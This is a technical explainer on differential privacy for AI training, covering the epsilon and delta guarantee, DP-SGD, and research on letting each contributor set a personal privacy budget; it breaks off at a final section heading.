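# Personal privacy budgets in differentially private AI training

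## What does differential privacy promise, and how does noise deliver it?

Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for publishing results computed from personal data. The result may be a single statistic or the parameters of a trained AI model, which are the numbers that determine how the model behaves. The standard limits how much any one person's data can change the probability of any result. A number called epsilon, or the privacy budget, sets this limit, and whoever runs the computation meets it by adding random noise. A smaller epsilon gives stronger protection but requires more noise, which reduces accuracy.

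The definition of differential privacy comes from a 2006 conference paper, later published in a journal as *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* by Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2016). Its use has since spread enough that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology issued final guidance in March 2025, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* by Near, Darais and colleagues (2025).

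A trained model may reveal information about its contributors, the people or organisations whose data was used to train it. Membership inference is an attempt to tell from a model whether a given record was in its training data. Membership alone can be sensitive. If every record in a training set came from a cancer clinic, anyone who learns that a person's record was included also learns that the person was a patient there. Memorisation is a model's ability to reproduce passages of its training data exactly or almost exactly.

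Contributors usually give their raw data to a trainer they trust, and the guarantee covers only what the trainer releases, so it does not protect the raw data from theft. Contributors who do not trust the trainer can add noise to their data before sharing it, but this generally reduces accuracy much more than having the trainer add the noise.

### The definition

Take two datasets that are identical except that one of them contains one extra record. Such datasets are neighbours. Let M be a randomised computation, which the literature calls a mechanism. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

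Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The probabilities come from the noise alone, since the data stay fixed. Adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any outcome, including the one an attacker would most like to see, by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance called delta.

Ignoring delta, suppose an outcome has a 10% chance when a contributor's record is absent. At an epsilon of 0.1, the factor e^ε is about 1.11, so the chance with the record present is at most about 11%. At an epsilon of 1, the factor is about 2.72 and the limit is about 27%. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a survey for practitioners, reports that epsilon is usually below 1 for simple database statistics and up to 10 for deep learning. At an epsilon of 10, the factor is about 22,000, so the inequality, taken literally, rules out very little.

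If delta is zero, the cap holds for every outcome, and the guarantee is called pure differential privacy. A delta above zero allows the cap to fail for some unlikely outcomes, and how badly it fails depends on the mechanism. In the worst case that *How to DP-fy ML* describes, each record has probability delta of triggering an output that could not occur without it, so an attacker who sees the output knows the record was there. Among n records, the expected number of such exposures is δn, so a delta of one in a million would expose one person in a million records on average. The survey therefore recommends a delta far below 1/n. It adds that common mechanisms, including the Gaussian one described below, do not fail this way, because a somewhat larger epsilon still holds when the stated one does not.

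Differential privacy limits the consequences of taking part in a study, but it does not stop anyone from learning facts about a population and applying them to its members. Dwork and colleagues give the example of Alice, whom an attacker knows to be a smoker. A differentially private study finds that smoking is associated with lung disease, and the attacker concludes that Alice is at high risk. The study has harmed Alice's privacy in an ordinary sense, but it would have reached the same finding with nearly the same probability if she had not taken part.

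Within that limit the guarantee is unusually strong, because it holds whatever else the attacker knows. In its privacy design for a system that trains models with data on users' devices, Google treats the published model parameters as the output. It assumes that the attacker has side information about the user and unlimited resources, and may be working with the developer and all the other users.

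Epsilons from different sources are not always comparable, because some researchers define neighbours by replacing one record with another instead of adding or removing one. A replacement is a removal plus an addition, so the same epsilon gives a guarantee roughly twice as strong under the replacement definition.

### Sensitivity, and noise on a count

The amount of noise a computation needs depends on its sensitivity, the most that one contributor's data can change the result. Suppose a hospital wants to publish how many of its patients have diabetes. Adding or removing one patient changes the count by at most 1, so the sensitivity is 1.

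The Laplace mechanism adds a random number from the Laplace distribution, whose density, (1/2b)·exp(−|x|/b), peaks sharply at zero and falls exponentially on both sides. The scale b equals the sensitivity divided by epsilon. With a true count of 1,000, the density of publishing a value z is proportional to exp(−ε|z − 1,000|). If one more diabetic patient joins the dataset, it is proportional to exp(−ε|z − 1,001|). The distances from z to 1,000 and to 1,001 differ by at most 1, so the two densities differ by a factor of at most e^ε for every z. The mechanism therefore meets the definition with delta equal to zero.

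The average size of the error equals b. At an epsilon of 1, the published count is off by 1 on average and by no more than 3 in 95% of releases. At an epsilon of 0.1, those figures rise to 10 and 30. For a count of 1,000, the average errors are 0.1% and 1%. The noise does not depend on the number of patients, so a national count in the millions would be barely affected at either setting, while a count of 20 would be nearly useless at an epsilon of 0.1.

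Some quantities have no sensitivity that can be stated in advance. For example, adding one person to a sum of incomes could change it by any amount. Analysts usually handle this by clipping, which means setting a ceiling and reducing every larger value to it. A lower ceiling requires less noise but distorts the sum more. Model training involves the same tradeoff.

### Why gradients get Gaussian noise

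Training a model involves computing a gradient for each example, which is a list of numbers, one per parameter, that gives the direction in which the model's error on that example rises fastest. Training moves the parameters in the opposite direction. To hide one example's gradient, the trainer must add noise to every number in the list, and the amount of noise depends on how the trainer measures the gradient's magnitude.

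The L1 norm of a vector is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The L2 norm is ordinary geometric length, the square root of the sum of squares. For the vector (½, ½, ½, ½) the L2 norm is 1 and the L1 norm is 2. In general a vector of L2 norm 1 with d equal entries has an L1 norm of √d, and no vector of that length has a larger one. Laplace noise must match the L1 sensitivity. Gaussian noise, which comes from the familiar bell curve, matches the L2 sensitivity. For epsilon below 1 the classical Gaussian mechanism uses the standard deviation

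σ = Δ₂ · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε,

where Δ₂ is the L2 sensitivity.

For the hospital's single count, Gaussian noise is worse than Laplace noise. With epsilon at 0.1 and delta at 0.00001, its standard deviation is about 48, against 14 for Laplace. Gaussian noise becomes the smaller of the two at about a dozen coordinates. For a model with 125 million parameters, √d is about 11,000, and the formulas give Laplace noise more than 3,000 times as large as the Gaussian noise on every coordinate. Trainers can also choose which norm to limit. *Bounding, Concentrating, and Truncating* (2020) observes that machine learning typically bounds high-dimensional vectors in L2, which makes Gaussian noise the natural fit.

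Training with Gaussian noise requires a nonzero delta. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, explains why using the privacy loss, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the observed output under the two neighbouring datasets. Under the Laplace mechanism, the loss never exceeds epsilon. Under Gaussian noise, the loss follows a bell curve with mean ρ = Δ²/(2σ²) and variance 2ρ. This curve has no upper limit, so no finite epsilon covers every outcome, and delta accounts for the very rare losses above epsilon.

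Recent work has weakened the case against Laplace noise in large models. In *LAP2*, Mohammady, Yang and colleagues (2026) clip gradients in L2, add Laplace noise, and prove a privacy bound by finding the worst-case arrangement of entries in an L2-clipped gradient. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million parameters, to classify sentences as positive or negative on the SST-2 benchmark, at an epsilon of 0.54. Their method reached 87.88% accuracy, compared with 87.16% for Gaussian noise and 48.97%, about chance, for Laplace noise with the usual L1 clipping. This suggests that Laplace noise has performed poorly mainly because of L1 clipping and the privacy accounting used with it, not because of the shape of the noise. The lead over Gaussian noise is under one percentage point, which is hardly a reason to switch by itself.

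### Repeated use, several records, and sampling

Analysts usually release more than one noisy answer about the same data, and comparing answers can reveal more than any one of them does alone. Steinke gives the example of an employer who pays for health benefits and sees how many employees are receiving cancer treatment. If the count goes up on the day a new person joins, the employer learns that person's diagnosis from two totals that each seem harmless. Adding separate noise to each total makes the difference noisy too, and composition theorems give the combined privacy loss.

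Under the basic theorem, the epsilons of several releases add up if the releases use independent noise. The probability of seeing a particular series of outputs is then the product of the separate probabilities, so the ratios between neighbouring datasets also multiply and their exponents add. Ten counts at an epsilon of 0.1 each therefore have a total epsilon of 1. People call this total a budget because an analyst can spend it on one accurate answer or spread it over several rougher ones. When the analyses use disjoint groups of people, the total is the largest single epsilon rather than the sum.

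For pure differential privacy, Steinke shows that no general bound on the total privacy loss of k releases is better than the sum of their individual losses. But the worst case in his proof occurs only if all k noise values fall on the same side, which has probability 2^−k. Allowing a small delta lets the analyst ignore such unlikely events, and the noise needed per answer then grows with √k instead of k. For 10,000 releases, the noise grows by a factor of 100 instead of 10,000. Training a model takes thousands of releases, so private training would be nearly impractical without this reduction. Programs called privacy accountants track the total privacy loss, and *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) notes that they give tighter bounds than the basic theorems.

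Once a private result is released, nothing anyone does with it can weaken the guarantee unless they use the original data again. This property is called post-processing. It means users can query a privately trained model any number of times, or copy it and study its parameters, with no further privacy loss for the contributors.

The guarantee as stated covers one record. If one person supplied k records, the cap for all of them together can be as high as k times epsilon. *How to DP-fy ML* works through a case in which each user supplies up to 20 examples and training gives each example an epsilon of 2 and a delta of 10⁻²⁴. For the user as a whole, epsilon becomes 40 and delta 4.7 × 10⁻⁶. Since e⁴⁰ is more than 10¹⁷, a cap at that level gives no meaningful protection. Two models with the same published epsilon can therefore offer a prolific writer very different protection, depending on the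 privacy unit, which is what the guarantee counts as one item: a text sequence, a document, or everything from one contributor.

Sampling works in the contributor's favour. Suppose a mechanism with parameters ε and δ runs on a random part of the data, and each record enters that part with probability p. Steinke proves that, measured against the full dataset, the parameters improve to

ε′ = ln(1 + p(e^ε − 1)) and δ′ = pδ.

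A given record is usually left out of the sample, so it cannot affect the output, and the attacker does not know whether it was included. With a sampling rate p of 1%, an epsilon of 1 falls to about 0.017. The reduction is proportionally much smaller when epsilon is large. At the same sampling rate, an epsilon of 8 falls only to about 3.4. The draws must also be sufficiently independent. A trainer who flips one coin to decide whether to use the whole dataset or none of it gets no meaningful benefit.

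### One step of DP-SGD

The standard private training method, differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), combines all of these pieces. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) gave it the form that most later work builds on. DP-SGD alters ordinary training, in which a program repeatedly takes a small batch of examples and moves the parameters slightly in the direction opposite to the batch's average gradient.

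Abadi and colleagues control each example's influence at every training step. They rejected training normally and adding noise to the finished parameters because nobody has a useful bound on how far one example can shift the result of a long training run, and noise sized for the worst case would ruin the model. The following illustration of one step assumes 60,000 training examples, a sampling rate of 1%, a clip norm of 1 and a noise multiplier of 4.

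1. The program includes each example in the batch with probability 1%, independently of the others. The batch holds about 600 examples, a few more or fewer each time.
2. It computes a separate gradient g for each example in the batch and clips it, dividing g by max(1, ‖g‖₂/C), where C is the clip norm. A gradient of length 5 shrinks to length 1 and keeps its direction. A gradient of length 0.4 stays as it is.
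3. It adds up the clipped gradients. One example can now change the sum by a vector of length at most 1, so the sensitivity is 1.
4. It adds Gaussian noise to every coordinate of the sum. The standard deviation is the noise multiplier times the clip norm, here 4.
5. It divides by 600, multiplies by a small step size called the learning rate, and moves the parameters in the opposite direction, the one that reduces the error.

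After the division, the noise on each coordinate has a standard deviation of about 0.007. A larger batch would reduce this noise further, but it would also raise the sampling rate, which weakens the protection that sampling gives. The noisy gradient is the private release in each step. Updating the parameters is post-processing of that release, and the final guarantee comes from composition over all the steps.

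Abadi and colleagues also improved the accounting. Their moments accountant tracks the distribution of the privacy loss over the whole run and converts it to an epsilon and a delta only at the end. Earlier methods converted at each step and lost precision each time. With a sampling rate of 1%, a noise multiplier of 4, a delta of 0.00001 and 10,000 steps, the best earlier theorem gave an epsilon of about 9.34, while the moments accountant gave 1.26. For the same noise and model, this lowers the proven cap on the change in any probability from a factor of about 11,000 to 3.5. Epsilon is a proven upper bound, so the true privacy loss may be smaller.

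The proof holds even against an attacker who knows the training procedure, sees the model's parameters and perhaps controls every other record in the training data. It also assumes that each example enters a batch independently, as in the first step above, which is not always true in practice. Abadi and colleagues report that practitioners shuffle the data and cut it into batches for efficiency, which is a different kind of sampling.

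### One epsilon for everyone

For a run of T steps at sampling rate q, Abadi and colleagues prove that DP-SGD meets a given epsilon and delta, within a certain range of epsilon, if the noise multiplier is at least a constant times

q · √(T · log(1/δ)) / ε.

If the rest of the run stays the same, an epsilon ten times smaller therefore requires ten times as much noise. Standard DP-SGD allows only one epsilon for all examples, because it uses the same sampling rate and clip norm for each example and adds noise to the sum of their gradients.

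But people want different levels of protection. Boenisch, Mühl and colleagues (2023) point out in *Have it your way* that a single epsilon has to satisfy the strictest contributor, since any larger value would break the promise to that person. Suppose that 9,999 contributors would accept an epsilon of 1 and one insists on 0.1. To keep everyone's data, the trainer has to use 0.1 for the whole run. This raises the average error in the hospital's count from 1 to 10, and in DP-SGD it multiplies the noise in every step by ten. The other 9,999 people get more protection than they asked for, and the model learns less from their data. The trainer could instead drop the strict contributor, which does little harm when there is only one. It does much more harm when a third of the contributors are strict, or when the strict ones are patients with a rare disease whom the model most needs to learn about.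 Personal budgets, which give each contributor a separate epsilon, are meant to avoid this choice.

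## What changes when each contributor sets their own epsilon?

With personal budgets, the cap in the definition of differential privacy depends on whose data is at stake. Jorgensen, Yu and Cormode (2015), in *Conservative or Liberal?*, introduced this idea under the name personalised differential privacy. Their definition starts from a list that gives every contributor u an epsilon of their own, εᵤ. A mechanism M meets the definition if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ that differ by one record belonging to contributor u, and for every set S of possible outputs,

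Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^εᵤ · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

One contributor can therefore have a cap of 0.1 and another a cap of 1, even though both records go into the same computation.

The usual rules of differential privacy apply to each contributor separately. If a trainer runs two analyses, a contributor's epsilons for the two add up, but if their data is used in only one, only that epsilon counts. As with a uniform epsilon, a personal epsilon limits the privacy loss from all of a contributor's data only if the trainer treats that data as one record.

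Alaggan, Gambs and Kermarrec independently developed a parallel definition in *Heterogeneous Differential Privacy* (2015). They had recommendation services in mind, where a user's profile is a list of items such as bookmarked web pages, and a user may care much more about some items than others. Each item i gets a weight vᵢ between 0 and 1, and the cap for changing that item is e^(ε·vᵢ). With a common epsilon of 2, a weight of 0.25 gives an item an epsilon of 0.5. A weight of 1 gives ordinary differential privacy, and a weight of 0 means the item cannot affect the output. Giving all of a user's items the same weight produces something close to the personal budgets of Jorgensen and colleagues.

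The idea of one epsilon per person is older than both papers. Ghosh and Roth (2010), in *Selling Privacy at Auction*, used it to study a market where an analyst pays people to use their data. In their example, a hospital already knows whether each patient has an embarrassing condition, and the analyst wants to estimate how many do. Patients state how much a loss of privacy would cost them, and the auction determines whose data to use, at what epsilon and for what payment, so patients do not choose an epsilon themselves.

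Ghosh and Roth also proved that an accurate count requires nearly everyone to give up a little privacy. Among 10,000 patients, any mechanism that gets within 100 of the true count at least two thirds of the time must use an epsilon of at least 0.0025 for at least 9,600 of them. If many contributors insist on an epsilon of zero, larger epsilons for the rest cannot guarantee an accurate count for the whole population.

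### How does the personal guarantee compare with a uniform one?

Alaggan and colleagues show that a mechanism that gives everyone the smallest epsilon on the list satisfies every personal budget. They also show that any mechanism that satisfies every personal budget satisfies ordinary differential privacy, but only at the largest epsilon, because the uniform definition has to hold for every record, including the one with that epsilon.

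If budgets range from 0.1 to 8, the lowest uniform epsilon the trainer can claim for the whole model is 8. That figure describes the least protected contributor, and the person who set 0.1 still has a cap of 0.1. If one contributor accepts unlimited use of their data, the model no longer has any finite uniform guarantee, but everyone else's personal cap stays in force. That choice might still hurt other people in practice, because one person's data may contain information about another.

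A trainer who uses personal budgets should publish more than one epsilon. A single figure of 8 would make the trainer look careless to the strictest contributors, and a single figure of 0.1 would be false for most of the others.

### Why can the budget not be part of the secret record?

A contributor might reasonably want to hide their budget as well as their data. The obvious way to do this is to include the budget in the record, making each record a triple (x, ε, δ) of data, epsilon and delta. Neighbouring datasets then differ by replacing one triple with any other. Both possible contributors must get the protection they asked for, so the cap for the pair uses the smaller epsilon and the smaller delta.

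*Limits of Personalizing Differential Privacy Budgets* (Cyffers and Ziani, 2026) proves in five short steps that this definition defeats the purpose of personal budgets. Cyffers and Ziani attribute the result to Kobbi Nissim, Salil Vadhan and David Xiao, and call it folklore because they had no published proof to cite.

1. Let ε\* and δ\* be the smallest epsilon and delta that any contributor may have. Take any two neighbouring datasets, D and D′. They agree everywhere except in one record, which is (x, ε, δ) in D and (x′, ε′, δ′) in D′.
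2. Build a third dataset, D″, by replacing that record with (x, ε\*, δ\*) and leaving everything else alone.
3. D and D″ differ in one record, and the smaller epsilon of the pair is ε\*. So Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε\* · Pr[M(D″) ∈ S] + δ\*.
4. D″ and D′ also differ in one record, and the smaller epsilon is again ε\*. So Pr[M(D″) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε\* · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ\*.
5. Substituting the second inequality into the first gives Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^(2ε\*) · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + (1 + e^ε\*) · δ\*.

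D and D′ were arbitrary, so the mechanism satisfies ordinary differential privacy for everyone at twice the smallest epsilon. If the options are 0.1, 1 and 8, everyone's effective epsilon is at most 0.2, even for people who chose 8. The trainer has to add almost as much noise as if everyone had chosen the strictest setting.

The third dataset is hypothetical, so ε\* only has to be an available choice. If the menu includes an epsilon of zero with a delta of zero, the output cannot depend on anyone's data. The argument holds for any statistic, model or kind of noise, so a more sophisticated mechanism would not help.

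### Separating the budget from the data

Most research avoids this result by redefining neighbours so that the data may vary but the list of budgets stays fixed. The third dataset in the proof changes someone's budget, so it is no longer a neighbour of D, and the third step fails. The trainer can then use each contributor's data as far as that person's budget allows, typically by sampling contributors with smaller budgets less often or giving their data less weight.

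When contributors set their own budgets, the privacy guarantee does not protect the budgets themselves. Jorgensen and colleagues treat the list of budgets as public, just as the single epsilon is public in ordinary differential privacy, and they assume that a budget reveals nothing about the contributor's sensitive data. They give the example of a politician who sets a strict budget for her browsing history because of her job, not because of anything in the history. People could also choose a budget when they sign up for a service, before they have generated any data. Jorgensen and colleagues warn that the protection may fail if a budget does reveal something about the sensitive data. *Mean Estimation Under Heterogeneous Privacy Demands* (2023) also explicitly assumes that a person's budget does not depend on their data and is not itself private.

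A contributor's choice of epsilon can itself reveal private information. Ghosh and Roth imagine that Alice visits an oncologist and afterwards values her privacy much more. Anyone who sees the change can guess why. In a hospital's training set, patients with a stigmatised disease may well choose stricter settings than patients with a broken arm, in which case the settings would partly reveal the diagnoses.

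Ghosh and Roth tried to treat people's valuations of privacy as private data too, and found that their auction could not work. Any estimate better than a blind guess of half the population requires the participants' epsilons to add up to at least about 0.29, so the analyst must pay at least about 0.29 times the lowest valuation in the group. Under pure differential privacy, a payment that is impossible for one set of valuations must be impossible for every set. Valuations can be arbitrarily high, so every finite payment is impossible for some group, and therefore for every group. Setting a maximum valuation would avoid the problem, but people with higher valuations would stay away, and the estimate would no longer represent the population.

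*Managing Correlations in Data and Privacy Demand* (Chaudhuri and Courtade, 2025) shows that the standard definition can fail badly when budgets and data are related. A mechanism that publishes everyone's budget satisfies the definition perfectly, because the definition does not count budgets as data. Keeping the budgets secret is not enough either. In the paper's main example, everyone with a sensitive trait chooses an epsilon of zero, everyone without it accepts unlimited use, and the attacker knows this. The mechanism computes an average weighted in proportion to each person's epsilon, adds noise to match, and clips the result to the range from −1 to 3.

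If every contributor has the trait, all the weights are zero and the noise is unlimited, so the output is either −1 or 3. Any other dataset of the same size gives a fixed value with no noise. An attacker who sees −1 or 3 therefore knows that every contributor has the trait, even though they all asked for complete privacy. The definition allows this because it only compares datasets in which one person's data changes and their budget stays the same, and here nobody's data could change without changing their budget.

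Alaggan and colleagues had already seen that budgets could leak, and proved that their mechanism also hides each weight. However, it protects weights only at the common epsilon. If someone gives an item a weight of 0, the item is completely protected, but their choice of that weight is protected only at the common epsilon.

### A definition that covers both

Chaudhuri and Courtade propose treating each contributor's data and budget as a pair and comparing datasets with and without that pair. Adding or removing a contributor with data x and budget ε may change the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε. The inequality resembles that of Jorgensen and colleagues, who also add or remove records, but here the mechanism must hide the budget as well as the data.

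This avoids the impossibility result because replacing one contributor with another counts as a removal followed by an addition. If a contributor with an epsilon of 0.1 is swapped for one with an epsilon of 8, the privacy loss can be at most 8.1, whereas the failed definition would have limited it to 0.1.

A contributor's epsilon limits how reliably an attacker can guess whether that person is in the dataset, even if the attacker knows everyone else's data and budgets. For a contributor with a budget of ε, any method of guessing will be right at most 1/(1 + e^−ε) of the time in at least one of the two cases, when the person is present or when they are absent. This limit is 50% at an epsilon of 0, the same as a coin toss, and rises to about 52% at 0.1, about 73% at 1 and above 99.9% at 8.

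The protection is weaker against an attacker who knows exactly how many people contributed. If the last contributor either has the disease and an epsilon of zero, or is healthy and accepts unlimited use, some mechanisms that meet the new definition let the attacker tell with certainty which is true. This is possible because the definition hides whether a strict contributor took part, but not whether a known participant is strict or lenient.

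Personal epsilons also reduce accuracy in a way that more data may not repair. If a person with an epsilon of zero joins the dataset, the distribution of outputs must stay the same, but the true number of people rises by one. The average output cannot equal the true number in both cases, so no mechanism can be unbiased for every possible relation between data and budgets. In one example, ten people have the value 0 and an epsilon of zero, ten have the value 1 and an epsilon of 1, and ten have the value 2 and accept unlimited use. The true average is 1, but one of the proposed mechanisms gives about 1.6 because it gives the most weight to the people who ask for the least privacy.

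Nobody knows how large this bias would be among real contributors. Chaudhuri and Courtade found no public dataset that pairs people's data with their privacy demands, so they asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to invent about 2,200 pairs of body weight and epsilon. Heavier people in the generated data chose much stricter budgets, with a correlation of −0.84 between weight and epsilon. Four of the five methods they tested kept an error that did not shrink as the dataset grew. The error of the fifth, a version of Jorgensen and colleagues' sampling method, shrank toward zero. On a second generated dataset, with education levels in place of weights, even the best method kept some error. These results show what happens when people's data and their privacy demands are strongly related, but the correlation reflects GPT-4o's assumptions about people and is not evidence of how real people choose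 their budgets.

Chaudhuri and Courtade point out that a uniform epsilon does not remove the bias, because people who find its protection too weak may refuse to take part, and their data is then missing altogether. Chaudhuri and Courtade's privacy definition does not yet include a delta, which they leave to future work. It therefore does not cover DP-SGD, whose Gaussian noise requires one.

### Can people choose an epsilon?

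The definitions assume that contributors can say how much privacy they want. User studies suggest that people have privacy preferences but little idea how to express them as an epsilon. Redmiles and colleagues (2021) found in *I need a better description* that people care about the kinds of leak that differential privacy limits and are more willing to share data when those leaks are less likely. They also found that organisations' descriptions of differential privacy set expectations haphazardly and can mislead people about what a given system protects.

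*Towards Effective Differential Privacy Communication for Users' Data Sharing Decision and Comprehension* (2020) tested how different descriptions affect people's willingness to share information in a survey for a health app. According to the paper, ordinary users probably can't choose an epsilon by understanding how the mechanism works. It also discusses an earlier experiment in which participants randomly altered their own answers to sensitive questions, at three strengths that corresponded to three epsilons. One interpretation of the results is that most people wanted strong protection, but some were put off because giving an altered answer felt like lying. This should matter less when a trusted trainer adds the noise, because contributors then provide truthful data.

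Better explanations may help, but nobody has shown which ones work. *Centering Policy and Practice* (2024), a review of research on making differential privacy usable, describes a study that found the usual descriptions of differential privacy insufficient for an informed decision. The study recommended either training people or giving them short standard labels, like the nutrition labels on food. Other researchers have found the training difficult. *To share or not to share* (2023) notes that earlier studies did not test whether particular values of epsilon meet people's requirements, or whether there is a point beyond which people refuse to share their data. It investigates what risk laypeople would accept when they give text to a language-processing system, and states the risk as a natural frequency, such as "73 times in 100".

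Chaudhuri and Courtade's limit on how often an attacker can guess correctly fits this format well. A contributor could read that an attacker trying to detect their record would be right at most 52 times in 100 at an epsilon of 0.1, 73 times at 1, and nearly every time at 8. Most people could compare those figures, even if they had never heard of epsilon. However, the figures describe a worst case, and a contributor might mistake them for a forecast.

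Jorgensen and colleagues expect that typical users will not choose numbers themselves. They suggest that an expert assign an epsilon to each of a few settings, such as low, medium and high privacy, and that users pick a setting. They expect values between 0.01 and 1 but regard the right choice of numbers as an open problem. This would make the decision easier for users by leaving the choice of numbers to the expert. Contributors cannot know how much privacy "high" provides unless they also see the number, since one company could use the word for an epsilon of 0.1 and another for 5.

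The organisation that sets the options also has a reason to steer people towards larger epsilons, which generally give it a more accurate model. Defaults are the simplest way to do this. Jorgensen and colleagues suggest 1 as a possible default, the weakest protection in their expected range, and Alaggan and colleagues likewise give every item the weakest privacy weight unless its owner changes it. These defaults are conveniences in research papers, but in a product they would determine the privacy of everyone who never opens the settings page.

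Worse service can also pressure people to accept weaker privacy. Alaggan and colleagues tested a program that matched users with similar interests, and the most privacy-conscious of three groups always got the poorest matches. A shared AI model would not create this penalty by itself, because everyone gets the same model whatever budget they set, but a company could create it by reserving features for contributors who set looser budgets. But Jorgensen and colleagues cite evidence that people with control over their privacy are more willing to contribute data and to do so truthfully. A fair menu of budgets may therefore bring in data that a single setting would lose.

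### Who is assumed to choose what?

Researchers don't yet have data from a large system on what budgets people would pick, so they have assumed a mix of budgets. Both 2015 papers divide people into three groups based on surveys of privacy attitudes, but the researchers chose the epsilon values for each group themselves.

| Group | Share in Alaggan and colleagues | Weight on each item | Share in Jorgensen and colleagues | Personal budget |
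|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most concerned | 34% | 0, 0.5 or 1 | 54% | 0.01 to 0.2 |
| In between | 43% | 0.5, 0.75 or 1 | 37% | 0.2 to 1 |
| Least concerned | 23% | 1 | 9% | 1 |

The shares come from a 2004 poll and a survey reported in 2005. Both predate the definition of differential privacy, so respondents were describing a general level of concern rather than choosing an epsilon. The budgets assigned to the groups matter as much as the shares. If Alaggan and colleagues' common epsilon is 1, the average budget is about 0.72 in their population and about 0.37 in the other. In the first population, even the most concerned people leave a third of their items at the weakest privacy setting.

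Both papers also assign budgets at random, independently of the data. This excludes the case where patients with a sensitive diagnosis choose stricter settings, and the bias that would result. The measured accuracy gains hold for the assumed budgets but could be larger or smaller for the budgets people would actually choose.

### How do training opt-outs compare?

In 2026, AI services typically let users switch off training on their conversations or leave it on, a much cruder choice than a personal budget. Opting out amounts to an epsilon of zero for the data it covers, because the probability of producing any given model is exactly the same whether or not that data exists. This is a stronger guarantee than any positive epsilon, provided that the company really leaves the data out. Even occasional use would break the guarantee because, as Ghosh and Roth note, everyone who might be included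 in a random sample loses some privacy, even if they aren't selected.

Opting in to training without differential privacy corresponds to an infinite epsilon. The model will not necessarily reveal the contributor's data, but nobody has proved a limit on how much that data can change the model, so the contributor has to rely on whatever other safeguards the company uses. Personal budgets would add options between this and opting out, for people who would accept limited use of their data.

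A yes-or-no switch is easier to understand because people don't need to know what epsilon is. But as with personal budgets, people's choices can reveal something about them, and the resulting data can be unrepresentative. Chaudhuri and Courtade's main example is equivalent to such a switch, since its two settings are zero and unlimited. If people with a particular illness tend to opt out, the model learns less about that illness, and no amount of data from everyone else fully replaces what is missing. Some of those people might have agreed to a budget of 0.1 or 1 if the service had offered one.

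## Can noise be added separately to each contributor's data?

The most direct way to honour personal budgets would be to add noise separately to each contributor's data, with more noise for people who want stricter privacy. This protects contributors well if they add the noise themselves before sending anything. But the separate noise from thousands of people adds up to far more than a trusted trainer would need to protect all of them together.

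### Noise added by each contributor

In the local model of differential privacy, each contributor randomises their own data and sends only the result. For any two values x and x′ that a contributor with budget ε might hold, and any set S of possible messages,

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S].

The guarantee covers each message separately, so contributors do not have to trust the collector. Anyone who steals the collected data gets only the noisy messages.

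For a yes-or-no question, a contributor can use randomised response, which means sending the true answer with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and the opposite answer otherwise. Someone with an epsilon of 1 tells the truth about 73% of the time, and someone with an epsilon of 0.1 about 52% of the time. The collector knows these rates and can correct the total for the expected number of false answers. Each person can choose their own epsilon without changing what anyone else has to do.

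Combining messages with such different amounts of noise is harder. *High-Probability Bounds For Heterogeneous Local Differential Privacy* (Aliakbarpour, Fallah and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem for averages. Each contributor i holds a number between −1 and 1 and adds Laplace noise of scale 2/εᵢ. The collector then takes a weighted average, with weights proportional to 1/(1 + 1/εᵢ²). A person with an epsilon of 0.1 gets about one fiftieth of the weight of a person with an epsilon of 1.

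When no budget exceeds 1, the squared error of this estimate is, with high probability, at most a constant divided by the sum of the εᵢ². Aliakbarpour and colleagues also prove that no other local method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Because the budgets are squared, 10,000 people with an epsilon of 0.1 give about the same accuracy as 100 people with an epsilon of 1. Local methods are practical for simple statistics from very large populations, and Google, Apple and Microsoft have deployed them.

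Repeated reporting makes the problem worse, since each contributor's epsilon has to cover several messages. *PLDP-IDS* (2026) considers a service that continually estimates how many drivers are in each region, where each driver chooses both an epsilon and the length of time it covers. Estimates for groups with small budgets vary widely, so the paper proposes collecting reports from only some of the drivers at each moment. Collecting fewer reports increases the sampling error but allows less noise in each report, and the method picks the number of reports that minimises the combined error.

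### How much accuracy does the local model lose?

Suppose a researcher wants the average of values held by 10,000 contributors, where each value is between 0 and 1 and each contributor has an epsilon of 1. In the local model, each contributor adds Laplace noise of scale 1, which has a standard deviation of about 1.41. Averaging 10,000 independent draws divides the standard deviation by the square root of 10,000, reducing it to about 0.014.

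In the central model, contributors give their true values to a trusted party, who adds noise once, to their average. Changing one person's value can move the average by at most 1/10,000, so Laplace noise of scale 0.0001 is enough. Its standard deviation is about 0.00014, which is 100 times smaller than with local noise. With n contributors, the local noise in the average is √n times the central noise. Both shrink as the dataset grows, but the central noise shrinks faster.

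If the 10,000 people are a random sample from a larger population, their average has a standard error of up to 0.005 from sampling alone. The central noise is negligible next to that, while the local noise is nearly three times as large. The researcher would need 100 million contributors to reduce the local noise to 0.00014.

The same arithmetic applies to the sum of gradients in DP-SGD. A trusted trainer adds noise once, to the sum. If that much noise were added separately to each gradient in a batch of 518,000 examples, the total noise would be √518,000, or about 720, times larger. The trainer would need a batch of about 268 billion examples to match the trusted trainer's noise in the average gradient. A trainer who receives gradients one by one also knows who sent them, so random sampling does not protect contributors from that trainer.

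The difficulty grows with the number of parameters. For averages of vectors with d coordinates and length at most r, Aliakbarpour and colleagues prove that the best achievable squared error is proportional to r²(d + log(1/β)) divided by the sum of the εᵢ², where β is the allowed probability of a larger error. If a model has 125 million parameters and everyone has an epsilon of 1, then, ignoring constants, it takes more than 125 million contributors to bring the error below the maximum length of a gradient. With a trusted trainer and Gaussian noise, about 50,000 would be enough. Both figures are for a single training step that uses each contributor's entire epsilon.

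### Why can shared noise not be personal?

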